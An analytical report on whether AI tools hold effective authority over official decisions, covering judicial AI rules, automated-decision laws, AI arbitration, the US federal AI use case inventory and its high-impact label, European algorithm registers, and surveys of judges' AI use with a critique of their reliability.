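American judges ask much more of the lawyers who appear before them than of themselves. Browning (2025), in *The Dawn of the “AI Judge”?*, counts more than sixty judges with orders or rules on AI use by lawyers and people representing themselves. One of the first orders, from Judge Brantley Starr in Texas, required a certificate that either generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or a person had checked what it drafted. Judges do not file such certificates for their own rulings. Several state supreme courts have adopted AI policies for judges and staff, but Browning found only two judicial ethics opinions on AI by spring 2025.

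California's Rule 10.430 required every court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy by December 2025. The policy must cover court staff in all their work, and judges in everything except deciding cases. When judges decide cases, only an advisory standard applies, which suggests that they consider disclosing AI use. Neither text therefore requires a Los Angeles judge in the Learned Hand pilot to tell the parties about it. Illinois may go further. The Illinois Supreme Court (2026) announced an 18-member standing committee on 24 November to develop safeguards and ethical standards for AI use in its courts.

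The federal rulemaking that had stalled by late 2026 appears to concern litigants, not judges' own use of AI, so it would not close this gap. The judiciary's published proposal, draft Federal Rule of Evidence 707, would apply the reliability test for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. The burdens that Law360 lists among the obstacles would fall on litigators. Misuse of AI was among the main topics when judiciary leaders met in September, according to Law360's *AI Flubs, More Secure PACER Get Judiciary Forum Spotlight*, but federal judges still have only the interim guidance and any local policy for their own research and drafting.

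No comparable rule requires people to write regulations. US agencies must follow minimum practices for high-impact AI, but the Administrative Procedure Act does not specify whether staff or software must read public comments and write the regulations.

### Where software's output takes effect

Some statutes let a computer make official decisions, and several are older than language models. The UK's Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make benefit decisions in place of an official. Australia's Migration Act lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions and treats each one as the minister's own, even if nobody in the department has seen the case. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act is stricter, and since 2017 has allowed fully automated decisions only if another law authorises them and the official would have had no discretion or room for judgment.

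The UK has since loosened its general rule too. It kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with provisions that took effect in February 2026. Significant automated decisions are now generally lawful, with tight limits only where they use sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them contest it and obtain human intervention. A human therefore often becomes involved only after the decision, and only if someone asks. A decision counts as automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can define by regulation what is meaningful.

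In arbitration, parties agree to have a private decision maker settle their dispute. The American Arbitration Association offers an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone, if both sides agree to use it. The system analyses the submissions and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews and signs. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026) quotes the association's chief technology officer, who describes the concept as "to let the AI lead", with a person there "to review and validate the AI's output". US courts can overturn an award only on narrow grounds, which don't include ordinary mistakes of law or fact, so the reviewer is often the last person who can correct such a mistake.

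If that reviewer reads only a polished draft award, they cannot readily tell whether the better case won or just the better-argued one. Suttle and David Lillis tested 20 models or model set-ups as judges, using appeal cases on which the real judges had split. Four other models argued the cases and were assigned to sides at random so that the merits favoured none of them. Over 24,000 trials, the stronger advocate in a pairing typically won 58% to 71% of the time. The strongest beat the weakest between 63% and over 90% of the time, depending on the judge model. The experiment included no human judges, who may be just as easy to sway.

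A signature doesn't always save an award. Suttle reports that a court in Quebec annulled one that appeared to be substantially AI-drafted.

Estonia does not belong on this list, although many accounts credit it with a "robot judge". The story goes back to a March 2019 *Wired* article, which reported that the Ministry of Justice had asked for an AI system to decide small claims of up to €7,000. The ministry denied this in a February 2022 statement, *Estonia does not develop AI Judge*, and said the public sector had never had such a project or ambition. The ministry was looking for ways to automate procedural steps in the courts.

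### Changes to watch for

For each text, the table lists who can check the person's part in the decision and a change that would signal a formal transfer of authority or bring one closer.

| Text | Who can check | Change to watch for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Data protection authorities and courts, usually after a complaint | A general permission for automated decisions, or a national law authorising automated judgments |
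| EU AI Act | National authorities, once the duties apply | An end to the oversight duty for tools that draft judgments |
| Colombia's T-323 and guidelines | Higher courts, case by case | Permission for AI to decide before a judge has reasoned |
| Brazil's Resolution 615 | National Justice Council and the courts, using internal records | An exception to the review requirement for routine cases |
| China's 2022 opinion | The courts' own hierarchy | Loss of the judge's right to decline AI assistance |
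| US interim guidance | Mainly judges themselves | A statute or rule under which orders take effect without a judge |
| Germany's procedure act | Administrative courts, if someone sues | Automation of decisions that involve discretion |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | The data protection regulator and courts | A regulation that counts routine approval as meaningful involvement |
| AI arbitration | Courts, on narrow grounds | Awards issued without a human arbitrator's signature |

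The German change would be the most significant, because it would let automated systems make judgments as well as calculations. Ministers could make the British change without a new Act, so it would be the easiest to miss.

### How a judge can comply without deciding

Suppose a judge opens an AI-drafted order denying a motion, confirms that the cited cases exist, corrects a date and signs it. In Brazil, the court's system has recorded that AI was used, and the judge can say she reviewed the draft. In China, the draft was only for reference, and she was free to ignore it. In a US federal court, she has verified the citations and accepts responsibility for the order. Under the EU AI Act, she had the authority and means to reject the draft.

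If a judge signs an AI-drafted order denying a motion but would have signed one granting it just as readily, the software decided the case. These rules mostly protect her ability to decide otherwise, and she has effective authority only if she uses that ability. A stricter rule could require her to write down a provisional view before opening the draft. That would give better evidence that she made the decision herself, but it would take up much of the time the software saves, and a busy judge could still comply by writing one careless line.

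The SCHUFA and T-323 rulings consider more than who signed the decision. SCHUFA examines how heavily the bank relied on the score, and T-323 examines whether the judge had reasoned through the case before using AI. Applying either test requires facts about how the decision was made, and the decision maker holds most of them.

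## What official inventories and registers record

Some governments require their agencies to publish lists of the AI systems they use. The 2025 edition of the US federal government's AI use case inventory, published in April 2026, had 3,611 entries. It is the easiest evidence of adoption to obtain because anyone can download it. The inventory wasn't designed to measure reliance on AI, though agencies have to assess something similar when they decide whether a use is "high-impact".

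### How the US inventory works

President Trump ordered the first inventories in December 2020, and Congress wrote the requirement into law in 2022 with the Advancing American AI Act. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, issues the instructions. Agencies send OMB their lists and post public versions on their websites, and OMB merges the public versions into one file.

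OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as a specific scenario in which an agency develops, buys or uses AI to advance its mission, improve its decisions or benefit the public. One chatbot can therefore account for several entries, and a single entry can cover a few employees or tens of thousands. Agencies report uses that are in development, in a pilot, deployed or retired, and a retired use stays on the list for one more year. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that about 9% of the 2025 entries were retired. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that where agencies gave a stage, nearly 60% of uses were pilots or not yet deployed, so fewer than half of those entries describe AI in regular use.

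The form has 23 general fields. They cover the problem the AI is meant to solve, its outputs, its vendor, its training data, its start date and whether it handles personal information. For deployed high-impact uses, the form has nine more fields, mostly multiple-choice questions about testing, monitoring, training and appeals. No field covers how many decisions the system affects or how often officials disagree with it.

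The duty to report applies only to the executive branch, so federal courts publish nothing comparable. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt, and any internal lists they keep are not public. Other agencies leave out national security systems and most research. They can also withhold entries that freedom of information law would let them keep secret, but not to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment. The Department of Justice (2025) withheld some details of its 2024 entries as sensitive to law enforcement. Brookings says the inventory also omits AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team that Trump set up in 2025.

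OMB's definition of AI also excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. So the inventory would not include a program that rejects every late application, even though its decisions take legal effect with no human involved.

### The high-impact label

OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the memo that governs agencies' own use of AI, defines a system as high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that 15 kinds of use are high-impact when AI is a principal basis for the decision. They include predicting whether prisoners will reoffend, identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risk posed by foreign nationals who want to enter the country, deciding claims for benefits and screening job applicants.

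The list of uses presumed to be high-impact does not include writing regulations or sorting public comments on them, even though one regulation can affect far more people than one benefits decision. The list is not exhaustive, so an agency could still decide that a drafting tool is high-impact.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt seven minimum practices for each high-impact use or stop using it. They must:

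- test the system before deployment;
- complete an impact assessment, which someone outside the project reviews;
- monitor performance and harm;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
- offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
- let users and the public give feedback.

The inventory records only some of this. For the oversight practice, agencies report whether the system has a fail-safe, but the form has no question about what the human overseer does.

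Small, short pilots are exempt from the required practices if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. That officer can also waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. Intelligence agencies do not have to follow the practices. The Defense Department must follow them outside its national security systems, but it publishes no inventory that outsiders could use to check whether it does.

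OMB rightly states that AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. But judging whether an output is a principal basis for decisions requires estimating how different those decisions would be without it, and OMB prescribes no way to do this. An official can make the judgment without running a test or checking how often people override the output.

The Biden administration used a wider test, covering AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Sorelle Friedler, who contributed to the Biden policy, told FedScoop that whether AI is a principal basis "can be really hard to tell", and that it is much easier to tell whether AI is part of the process at all. She also thinks the principal-basis wording could give agencies a loophole. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler, 2025) describes the two administrations' memos as "intermediate instruments",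 which turn general principles into working procedures.

Brookings found that two agencies within the Department of Homeland Security applied the "high-impact" label differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement decided that uses were not high-impact when the AI's output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection labelled such uses high-impact, while noting that the output was not the sole basis for action. Customs and Border Protection's reading better fits the memo that defines high-impact uses, because the memo's phrase "a principal basis" allows for other bases, including an officer's own judgment.

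Agencies across the government listed 110 uses that were presumed high-impact but that they determined were not. Brookings also matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that carried the Biden administration's risk labels, 175 were relabeled high-impact and 32 were not, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. For more than half of these downgrades, agencies said the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight other uses received a risk label for the first time.

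FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact. OMB presumes that screening applicants is a high-impact use, so the classification of a hiring tool now depends largely on whether it supports an evaluation or is a principal basis for it.

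### Why the growth figures disagree

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* counts 56 submitting agencies, while Brookings counts 41 that documented individual uses. The rest may be agencies like the US International Trade Commission, which submitted a list with no individual entries. The two sources' growth figures, 105% and 69% respectively, differ because they start from different totals for 2024.

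The lower total, 1,757, probably comes from an early version of the 2024 inventory, which the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* dates to 16 December 2024. Agencies kept adding entries, and FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way* puts the final total at 2,133. That total probably matches the version on the code-sharing site GitHub, *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025), whose summary is dated 23 January 2025. The later total is the better base because the early version was incomplete.

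Even 69% overstates the growth in use. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that neither its strategy nor its actual use had changed much. NASA had started to report research and development uses that it previously left out. The Energy Department's entries rose by 330% to 340, and in the past its totals have also changed with how it treated research.

| Comparison | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
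| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2024 count | 1,757 | 3,611 | just over 105% |
| Final 2024 count | 2,133 | 3,611 | 69% |
| Final count without NASA | 2,115 | 3,186 | 51% |
| Final count without NASA or Energy | about 2,036 | 2,846 | about 40% |

Some of the Energy Department's increase may be real, so the last row is a cautious figure rather than a correction.

OMB also pushed the count down in 2025 by letting agencies report 20 common uses of commercial software collectively, unless a use is high-impact. An agency can now report in a single line that all its offices draft with AI. The 20 uses include writing first drafts, summarising long reports and searching an agency's own information, which make up much of the preparation that shapes official decisions.

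The US International Trade Commission (USITC), which rules on disputes over unfair imports, reported its use of AI for drafting only in general terms. USITC's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) records "Y" for generating first drafts of documents, names Microsoft's Copilot and puts the number of licences or users at 1 to 100. The entry does not show whether staff used Copilot for press releases or for drafts of the commission's rulings. The Treasury did report its tool for finding and redrafting rules, but an agency whose lawyers draft rules in Copilot could file an entry as general as the commission's.

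General chatbots are the most widely adopted AI tools. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said in remarks reported by FedScoop that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had given at least one major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees in 2025. Agencies have not handled commercial tools consistently in their inventories, where Government Executive counted 102 individual entries naming Copilot.

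High-impact entries are just as unevenly distributed. Veterans Affairs reported 215 of the 445, including tools that summarise clinical data and a voice bot for its call centres. Those 215 make up 59% of its entries, compared with 7% of all other agencies' entries. The Department of Health and Human Services, which also works in medicine and has the longest list, labelled very few of its entries as high-impact. Veterans Affairs may use riskier systems or apply the label more readily.

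The next edition may be even harder to compare. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that Trump had ordered agencies on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. An executive order cannot amend the statutory definition of AI that the inventory uses, but OMB could change how agencies interpret it. The Department of Transportation already uses the new term in the title of its *DOT Consolidated Super Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026), so a search of dataset titles for "AI" would miss it.

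### Comments, investigations and prisoners

Two agencies have disclosed tools that sort public comments on proposed rules. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports a rule, opposes it or is neutral, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. The Department of Transportation uses an agent to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. But a label such as "supports" can leave out a serious objection from someone who favours the rule overall. OMB's form has no field for which rules a tool has worked on, how many comments staff read themselves or how often they corrected the tool, so commenters can't learn from the inventory whether a person read what they sent.

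The civil rights office at Health and Human Services, which investigates complaints about discrimination and health privacy, reported a pilot of ChatGPT. The entry, which FedScoop quotes, gives "staffing shortages" as the problem. Investigators use ChatGPT to explain legal concepts in plain language and to find patterns in court rulings that affect Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The office classed this use as law enforcement. Legal research of this kind can determine which complaints look strong. Investigators have less time to read the rulings themselves when the office is short of staff, and the form has no field to show whether they do.

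Inventory entries can leave basic questions unanswered even about a well-known system such as PATTERN, a tool that predicts whether federal prisoners will reoffend. Brookings found that one Justice Department office labelled PATTERN high-impact while another labelled what appears to be the same tool not high-impact, although it has played a part in deciding who is eligible for early release. The inventory gives no details of how the department manages the risk. According to FedScoop, one entry describes PATTERN as agentic AI in use since July 2025, but the Bureau of Prisons was already using it years earlier, as a score that adds up points for factors such as age and criminal history. The entry may describe a new version, or someone may have filled in the form wrongly. It also does not show how many prisoners were kept in prison because of their scores, or how often staff departed from the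 scores.

Some entries concern control over the agencies themselves. The Administration for Children and Families, another part of Health and Human Services, reported two tools that search job descriptions and grants for conflicts with Trump's orders against diversity programmes. The entry would be the same whether staff cancelled whatever the software flagged, which would give it considerable effective authority over grants, or only used its output as a list of items to review, which would give it much less.

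### What auditors and researchers found

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined early inventories. Twenty agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI for fiscal year 2022, but only about 200 were in operation. Fifteen of the 20 inventories had incomplete or inaccurate data, and two included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI.

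The next consolidated list, for 2023, had only 710 entries. Federal use of AI is unlikely to have fallen by 40% in the year after ChatGPT's release. NASA's counts are stranger. It was one of the two agencies with the most uses in GAO's review, but it then reported 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025.

The 2024 edition was more consistent but still counted some things several times. CFR, a foreign policy think tank, found that the Energy Department listed one AI-assisted word processor three times, and that the Justice Department's 240 systems served only about 100 to 110 distinct purposes. In the later data, Brookings found that some offices listed statistical programming languages such as R as AI uses and others did not. Several agencies also omitted the identifying numbers that would let researchers follow a system from year to year.

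Brookings's most serious finding is that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about managing risk. That figure includes practices that agencies described as "in process" for systems already in operation. When a field is blank, the public cannot check whether anyone tested the system, though someone may have. Friedler noticed that Veterans Affairs published more about its safeguards in 2024 than in 2025.

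The FBI was among the agencies with gaps. It reported 50 AI uses for 2025, up from 19, and nine of its law enforcement uses were high-impact, according to MeriTalk. When the Justice Department posted the list in January 2026, none of the FBI's deployed high-impact uses had completed the required steps, FedScoop reported. Agencies could keep such systems running until the April deadline, Biometric Update noted, so the FBI was not yet breaking the rules. Around that deadline, several agencies revised their inventories. Some added detail, and some removed the high-impact label, which also removed the duty to complete the steps.

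An annual list also goes out of date quickly. Later in 2026, the FBI's chief AI officer, Katie Noyes, said the bureau had 139 approved uses (FedScoop, 2026). That is far more than the 50 in the inventory, though some approved uses may not qualify for it.

In September 2026, the Small Business Administration's inspector general, its internal watchdog, said the agency needed to classify high-impact AI uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Such audits have mostly examined what agencies list and how they label it. They do not estimate how many systems are missing from inventories across the government.

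### Registers in Europe

The Dutch national audit office asked 70 central government organisations in 2024 which AI systems they used or were developing, and counted 433. Only 5% of them appeared in the public algorithm register, which the government had launched in December 2022. No general law requires Dutch bodies to register, but many municipalities do. The register had roughly a thousand entries by 2025, but it also accepts simpler algorithms that OMB would not count as AI, so the number of entries is a poor guide to how well it covers AI in central government.

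The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a form that public bodies fill in for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public, or that interact directly with the public. "Significantly influence" is a lower bar than "a principal basis". The government made the standard mandatory for its departments in February 2024, through policy, not law, and later extended the requirement to some of the public bodies that report to them. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee found that they had published only 33 records by January 2025, though more have followed.

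Each full UK record is more informative than a typical US entry. The department has to describe how the tool fits into the decision, how often officials use it, what people decide and review, and how someone can appeal. These are the department's own descriptions, and "a caseworker makes the final decision" can be true even if the caseworker agrees with the tool every time. Still, OMB's form doesn't require agencies to describe the human part of the process at all.

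The EU's database would be the first of these registers to cover courts. Under the EU AI Act, providers must register most kinds of high-risk system before selling them or putting them into service, and public authorities must register their use of these systems. A tool that drafts judgments would therefore have a public entry, and a court that used it would probably have to be listed too. Entries on policing, migration and border control will go into a section that only the authorities can read. The high-risk rules have been postponed to December 2027, so the database can show little before then.

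| Register | Who reports | Main gaps | Evidence on compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US inventory | Federal executive agencies | Courts, defence, intelligence | Over 85% of deployed high-impact uses lack some required risk information |
| UK standard | Departments and some other public bodies | Judges, national security | 33 records by January 2025 |
| Dutch register | Public bodies, with no general legal duty | Anything a body chooses not to register | 5% of 433 central government AI systems in 2024 |
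| EU database | Providers and public authorities | Police and migration entries not public | Main duties not yet in force |

The gap between the UK's 33 records and the US's 3,611 entries mostly reflects differences in compliance and in the rules about what to report, so these counts cannot be used to rank countries by how much AI their officials use.

### Fields that would reveal authority

A count of systems can show which agencies report using AI, what kinds of work they use it for and which suppliers provide it. It can also show how much agencies depend on contractors, who were involved in 72% of the deployed uses whose developers Brookings could identify. To show who makes decisions, agencies would need to report on the decisions as well as the systems.

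| Field | What the agency would report |
| --- | --- |
| Share of decisions touched | Decisions in which an official saw the AI's output, divided by all decisions of that type |
| Override rate | Share of recommendations that officials rejected or changed, with changes of outcome separate from edits to wording |
| Review time | The median time before approval, and the length of the material |
| Order of work | Whether officials record their own view before they see the output |
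| Reversal test | How far decisions on mock or past cases change when the AI's advice is reversed |

The fields are most useful together. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year and its officials override the AI's advice 1% of the time. They would accept the advice in 198 cases if the AI advises on 2% of decisions, and in 9,405 if it advises on 95%. The current inventory would show one entry either way. Review times and a reversal test would help show how many of those acceptances were automatic.

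Agencies would have reasons to object. If override rates were published, managers might be tempted to demand a few token disagreements, so agencies need to count changes of outcome separately. Reversal tests take staff time and do not suit every tool. But agencies could begin with deployed high-impact uses, which number at most 445. Police forces could publish most of these rates without revealing how they investigate.

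Getting accurate answers is harder, especially from agencies that already leave simpler questions blank. Staff asked how long they spent on a review would probably guess, and few would report a time as short as three minutes. Software can instead record when an official opened a draft, what changed and when the official approved it. Brazil's courts must already record automatically when generative AI helps write a ruling, and an agency could extend such records to cover the first three fields.

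## What judges and officials report about their own use

Inventories leave out the US federal courts and the chatbots on officials' own phones, so researchers mostly have to ask judges and officials what they use. In December 2025 a team led from Northwestern University emailed a five-minute questionnaire to a random sample of federal judges. Just over 60% of those who replied had used an AI tool in their judicial work, and two judges said they used AI to "make decisions".

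### A random sample of federal judges

For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) randomly selected 502 judges from a list of 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges, taking about 29% of each type. Of those selected, 112 replied. The judges first reported how often they used each of 12 products at work, including six general chatbots, such as ChatGPT, and six legal tools, such as Westlaw's AI research.

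Of the federal judges surveyed, 22.4% used at least one AI tool weekly or daily, 19.6% monthly and 19.6% rarely, while 38.4% had never used any. The adoption reported in Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* therefore includes any judge who tried ChatGPT even once. Without the judges who answered "rarely", the share falls from 61.6% to 42%. Westlaw's AI research was the most common product, at 38%, followed by ChatGPT at 29%.

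Next, 110 judges answered a checklist question about what they used AI for. Legal research was the most common use, ticked by 33 judges (30%), followed by document review, ticked by 17. Only two (1.8%) used AI to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions. Five (4.5%) used it to "inform decisions" and two (1.8%) to "make decisions".

At least 28 of the 33 judges who did legal research with AI did not tick "inform decisions", although that is the purpose of legal research. Some may use AI only on side issues. Others may feel that AI research doesn't inform their rulings because they apply their own judgment to it first. But a judge can rely on AI research without ticking that box.

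The drafting figure is low partly because judges were reporting their own use, and a judge whose clerk writes the first draft can truthfully report that she drafts nothing with AI. When asked about other people in their chambers, 40% of judges reported AI use for legal research, and 45% said their staff did not use AI at all.

A third of judges permitted AI use in chambers, including 7% who encouraged it. Another 20% formally prohibited it, 18% discouraged it, 24% had no official policy, and the few who remained had no staff. These categories don't reliably show what a judge allows. One judge who "formally prohibited" AI lets clerks use Westlaw's AI for legal research, while one who encouraged AI forbids using it to generate any part of an order or opinion, so the two chambers may use AI in much the same way.

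The evidence is weakest for appeals judges, whose rulings bind the most other courts, because only six of the 51 replied. All six had used at least one of the tools, and the 43 judges who never had were all in other courts. Two of the six used one at least weekly, and three had no official policy for their staff. Jaitley and colleagues treat these replies as anecdotal and give a margin of error of plus or minus 39 percentage points for a 50% answer from this group.

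### How much 112 replies can support

Two of the 110 judges who answered reported using AI to make decisions. If those 110 were a random sample of all federal judges, the 95% confidence interval for the share who do so would be about 0.5% to 6.4%, or between 9 and 111 judges nationwide. The interval for drafting filed documents would be the same, because the number who reported that use was also two. For "inform decisions", it would be about 2% to 10%.

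The two ticks for AI making decisions are doubtful. Fifteen of the 110 judges chose "I don't use AI in my work" after reporting, two questions earlier, that they used at least one of the listed products, three of them weekly. With that many contradictory answers, two judges could easily have ticked the wrong box. They could also have read it loosely, since a judge who lets software pick hearing dates might honestly say that it makes decisions. If the 15 judges' second answer is the right one, the headline share who have used AI in judicial work drops from 62% to 48%.

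Non-response is a bigger problem. Of the 502 judges in the sample, 390 did not reply. If r is the share of those 390 who have used AI at work, the share for the whole sample is:

(69 + 390 × r) / 502

The 69 are the respondents who had used it. The table applies the same sum to weekly or daily use, which 25 respondents reported.

| If the 390 judges who did not reply ... | Ever used AI at work | Use it weekly or daily |
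| --- | --- | --- |
| never use it | 14% | 5% |
| use it at half the respondents' rate | 38% | 14% |
| use it at the same rate | 62% | 22% |
| use it at one and a half times the rate | 86% | 31% |
| all use it | 91% | 83% |

The first and last rows are implausible, but it is quite possible that the judges who did not respond used AI at half the respondents' rate. In that case, a minority of federal judges, rather than most, would have used it. For a majority of the sample to have used AI, about 47% of the nonrespondents must have used it.

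Daniel Linna, who co-led the study, told Northwestern Engineering that a random sample provides "a good foundation for extrapolating" to all federal judges, subject to the usual limits of surveys. Random selection is better than asking volunteers at a conference, but it only stops the researchers from choosing who takes part. More than three quarters of the selected judges chose not to take part, so those who did may not be representative of all federal judges.

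Instead of filling in the questionnaire, four judges emailed to say that they don't use AI. Other non-users may also have thought the survey wasn't for them and deleted it, which would make the 62% figure too high. This is only weak evidence, though, because judges who do use AI also had reasons not to respond.

The answers are also a year old. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (March 2026) reported that federal judges were increasingly exploring generative AI for jury instructions, procedural histories and hearing questions. Magistrate Judge Anthony Porcelli had used a tool during a hearing to research a point that came up. The 1.8% figure for drafting filed documents is probably too low by now, though a few judges' remarks at a conference aren't enough to estimate by how much.

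### Interviews with early adopters

The National Center for State Courts (NCSC) and the Thomson Reuters Institute interviewed 13 judges for an hour each. The judges came from ten states and every level, including chief justices, trial judges and specialists in bankruptcy and probate. All 13 used generative AI, but the organisers had looked for early adopters, so the interviews don't show how common such use is.

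The interviews are more useful for learning what keen users do with AI. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that the judges found the biggest gains in administrative work, such as planning training events and drafting speeches. Some also had AI summarise long filings or draft written work. The summaries deserve more attention than the speeches because they can replace the judge's own reading of one side's case.

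Even these enthusiasts all agreed that judges must still make the decisions, so a judge who had departed from that norm would find this hard to admit to an interviewer, or to herself. An interviewer with an hour could learn more by going through a judge's last few rulings and asking what she had read before she decided.

### Surveys of other courts

Thomson Reuters (2025) surveyed judges and staff in US state, county and municipal courts, and only 17% said their court was using generative AI. This is consistent with the Northwestern figure, because a clerk in a court with no official tool would correctly answer no even if a judge there used ChatGPT every day. In the same survey, 48% said they lacked the time to get their work done, and people short of time have the most reason to accept a draft without checking it.

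UNESCO (2024), the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, reports that 44% of the "judicial operators" it surveyed in 2023 had used AI tools for work. *Use of AI tools in the Colombian Judiciary* (Gutiérrez and Peralta, 2025) reports that UNESCO found the 563 respondents, from 96 countries, through its own network, and that they included prosecutors, lawyers and researchers as well as judges. It also reports that half of those who had used AI had done so only monthly or once. UNDP, the UN's development agency, cites the survey as showing that 44% of judicial operators "already use AI tools in their work", without mentioning who the respondents were or how seldom many of them used AI.

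Gutiérrez and Peralta focus mainly on Colombia, where 29% of 3,152 judicial staff told the judiciary's governing council in July 2024 that they had used an AI tool that made their work easier or faster. The share who had tried AI at all may be higher, since anyone who found it useless would presumably have said no. Among a separate group of staff who signed up for a 50-hour course on AI, 34% had used AI for work at the start and 56% at the end. The course probably encouraged some to try it. But only 824 people answered the second questionnaire, compared with 1,391 for the first, and the researchers could not match individuals' answers, so part of the rise may come from less interested students dropping out.

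Brazil ran the largest of these surveys. Its National Justice Council emailed every active judge and court employee in May 2024, and 1,681 judges and 16,844 staff replied. *O uso da Inteligência Artificial Generativa no Poder Judiciário Brasileiro* (Maranhão, 2024) reports that about half of each group had used generative AI, counting personal uses such as planning a holiday. Only about a sixth had used it professionally.

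| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jaitley and colleagues | 112 US federal judges, December 2025 | Any of 12 named tools, ever, in judicial work | 62% |
| Thomson Reuters | US state and local court staff, 2025 | The respondent's court uses generative AI | 17% |
| UNESCO | 563 judges, lawyers and others, 2023 | Any AI tool for work, even once | 44% |
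| Gutiérrez and Peralta | 3,152 Colombian judicial staff, July 2024 | An AI tool that made work easier or faster | 29% |
| Maranhão | 1,681 Brazilian judges, May–June 2024 | Generative AI in any part of life | 49% |

The differences in the last column are at least partly due to differences in the column before it, so they are not a sound basis for ranking countries or inferring a trend from 2023 to 2025.

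The Brazilian survey also shows that a large number of replies does not solve the problem of non-response. With 1,681 judges, the sampling error is only about two percentage points. But 91% of Brazil's judges did not answer, so the true share who have used generative AI could in principle be anything from 5% to 95%. Maranhão argues that there is no selection bias because respondents resembled the whole judiciary in age and gender. That doesn't follow, since judges of the same age and gender can differ in their interest in AI. Among judges who were taking a degree course, 61% had used generative AI, compared with 47% of the rest, so a survey that attracted a disproportionate number of these judges would overstate use even if respondents' ages matched those of the whole judiciary.

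A survey of Brazilian judges found more than three times as many using generative AI to search for case law when it asked about that task directly as when it included the task in a long list. About 125 of the judges who used generative AI ticked case-law search on a list of 20 uses. When another question asked all the judges how often they consulted each of six sources of case law, 412 said they used ChatGPT or a similar tool at least occasionally. Some of the difference may come from judges who ticked a similar option on the list, such as the one for precedents. The Northwestern team's two-judge and five-judge results also come from a long list.

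### Where self-reports go wrong

Embarrassment may lead respondents to under-report their use of AI. The Northwestern team promised confidentiality but required an email address, and the survey went out soon after news reports of judges issuing orders with AI errors. One judge wrote that if they published invented citations, "I'd have to give serious consideration to resigning." Maranhão reports that most respondents in Brazil do not tell colleagues or superiors when they use generative AI, and they were answering questions from the organisation that oversees the courts. Some judges may also exaggerate their use to seem modern, but with AI errors in the news, hiding it seems more likely.

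Other judges leave some AI use out of their answers because they don't think of it as AI. Jaitley and colleagues deliberately didn't define the term, and one respondent asked whether text prediction counted. Another mentioned looking at the Gemini answers that appear above Google's search results. Some of the 15 contradictory replies may come from judges who use Westlaw's AI research every week but think of it simply as Westlaw. A list of products would also miss indirect use, such as that of one judge who uses no AI tools but whose spouse does and passes on the research.

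Judges' reports are an unreliable guide to whether their clerks use AI. The questionnaire had no "don't know" option for staff use, so two judges wrote under "other" that they did not know or were not certain whether their staff used it. Other judges in doubt could just as easily have ticked "They don't use AI in their work". Clerks may also have good reason to hide their use. One respondent said that staff caught using AI would probably lose their jobs.

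All of these problems probably make AI use look rarer than it is, but counting anyone who has ever tried a tool makes it look more common. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. Researchers can check some of these reports against estimates based on the text of rulings, but only for AI use that leaves traces in the wording.

### Questions that would measure reliance

The Colombian course survey came closest to addressing reliance. Among staff who used chatbots, only 4% at the start of the course and 1% at the end said they used the answers without checking or correcting them. Most said they either checked the answers or used them to understand a subject before writing their own text. This is mildly reassuring, but respondents could easily tell which response would look bad, especially after 50 hours of training in responsible use. The question was also about usual practice,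 and someone who usually checks may still skip it when busy.

Questions about recent, countable decisions would be harder to answer with a principle. A judge could be asked about her last ten rulings on contested motions:

- In how many had you settled on a result before you saw any AI output, including output in a clerk's memo?
- In how many of those did you change the result after seeing it?
- In how many did you accept an AI tool's account of a precedent or exhibit that neither you nor your staff opened?

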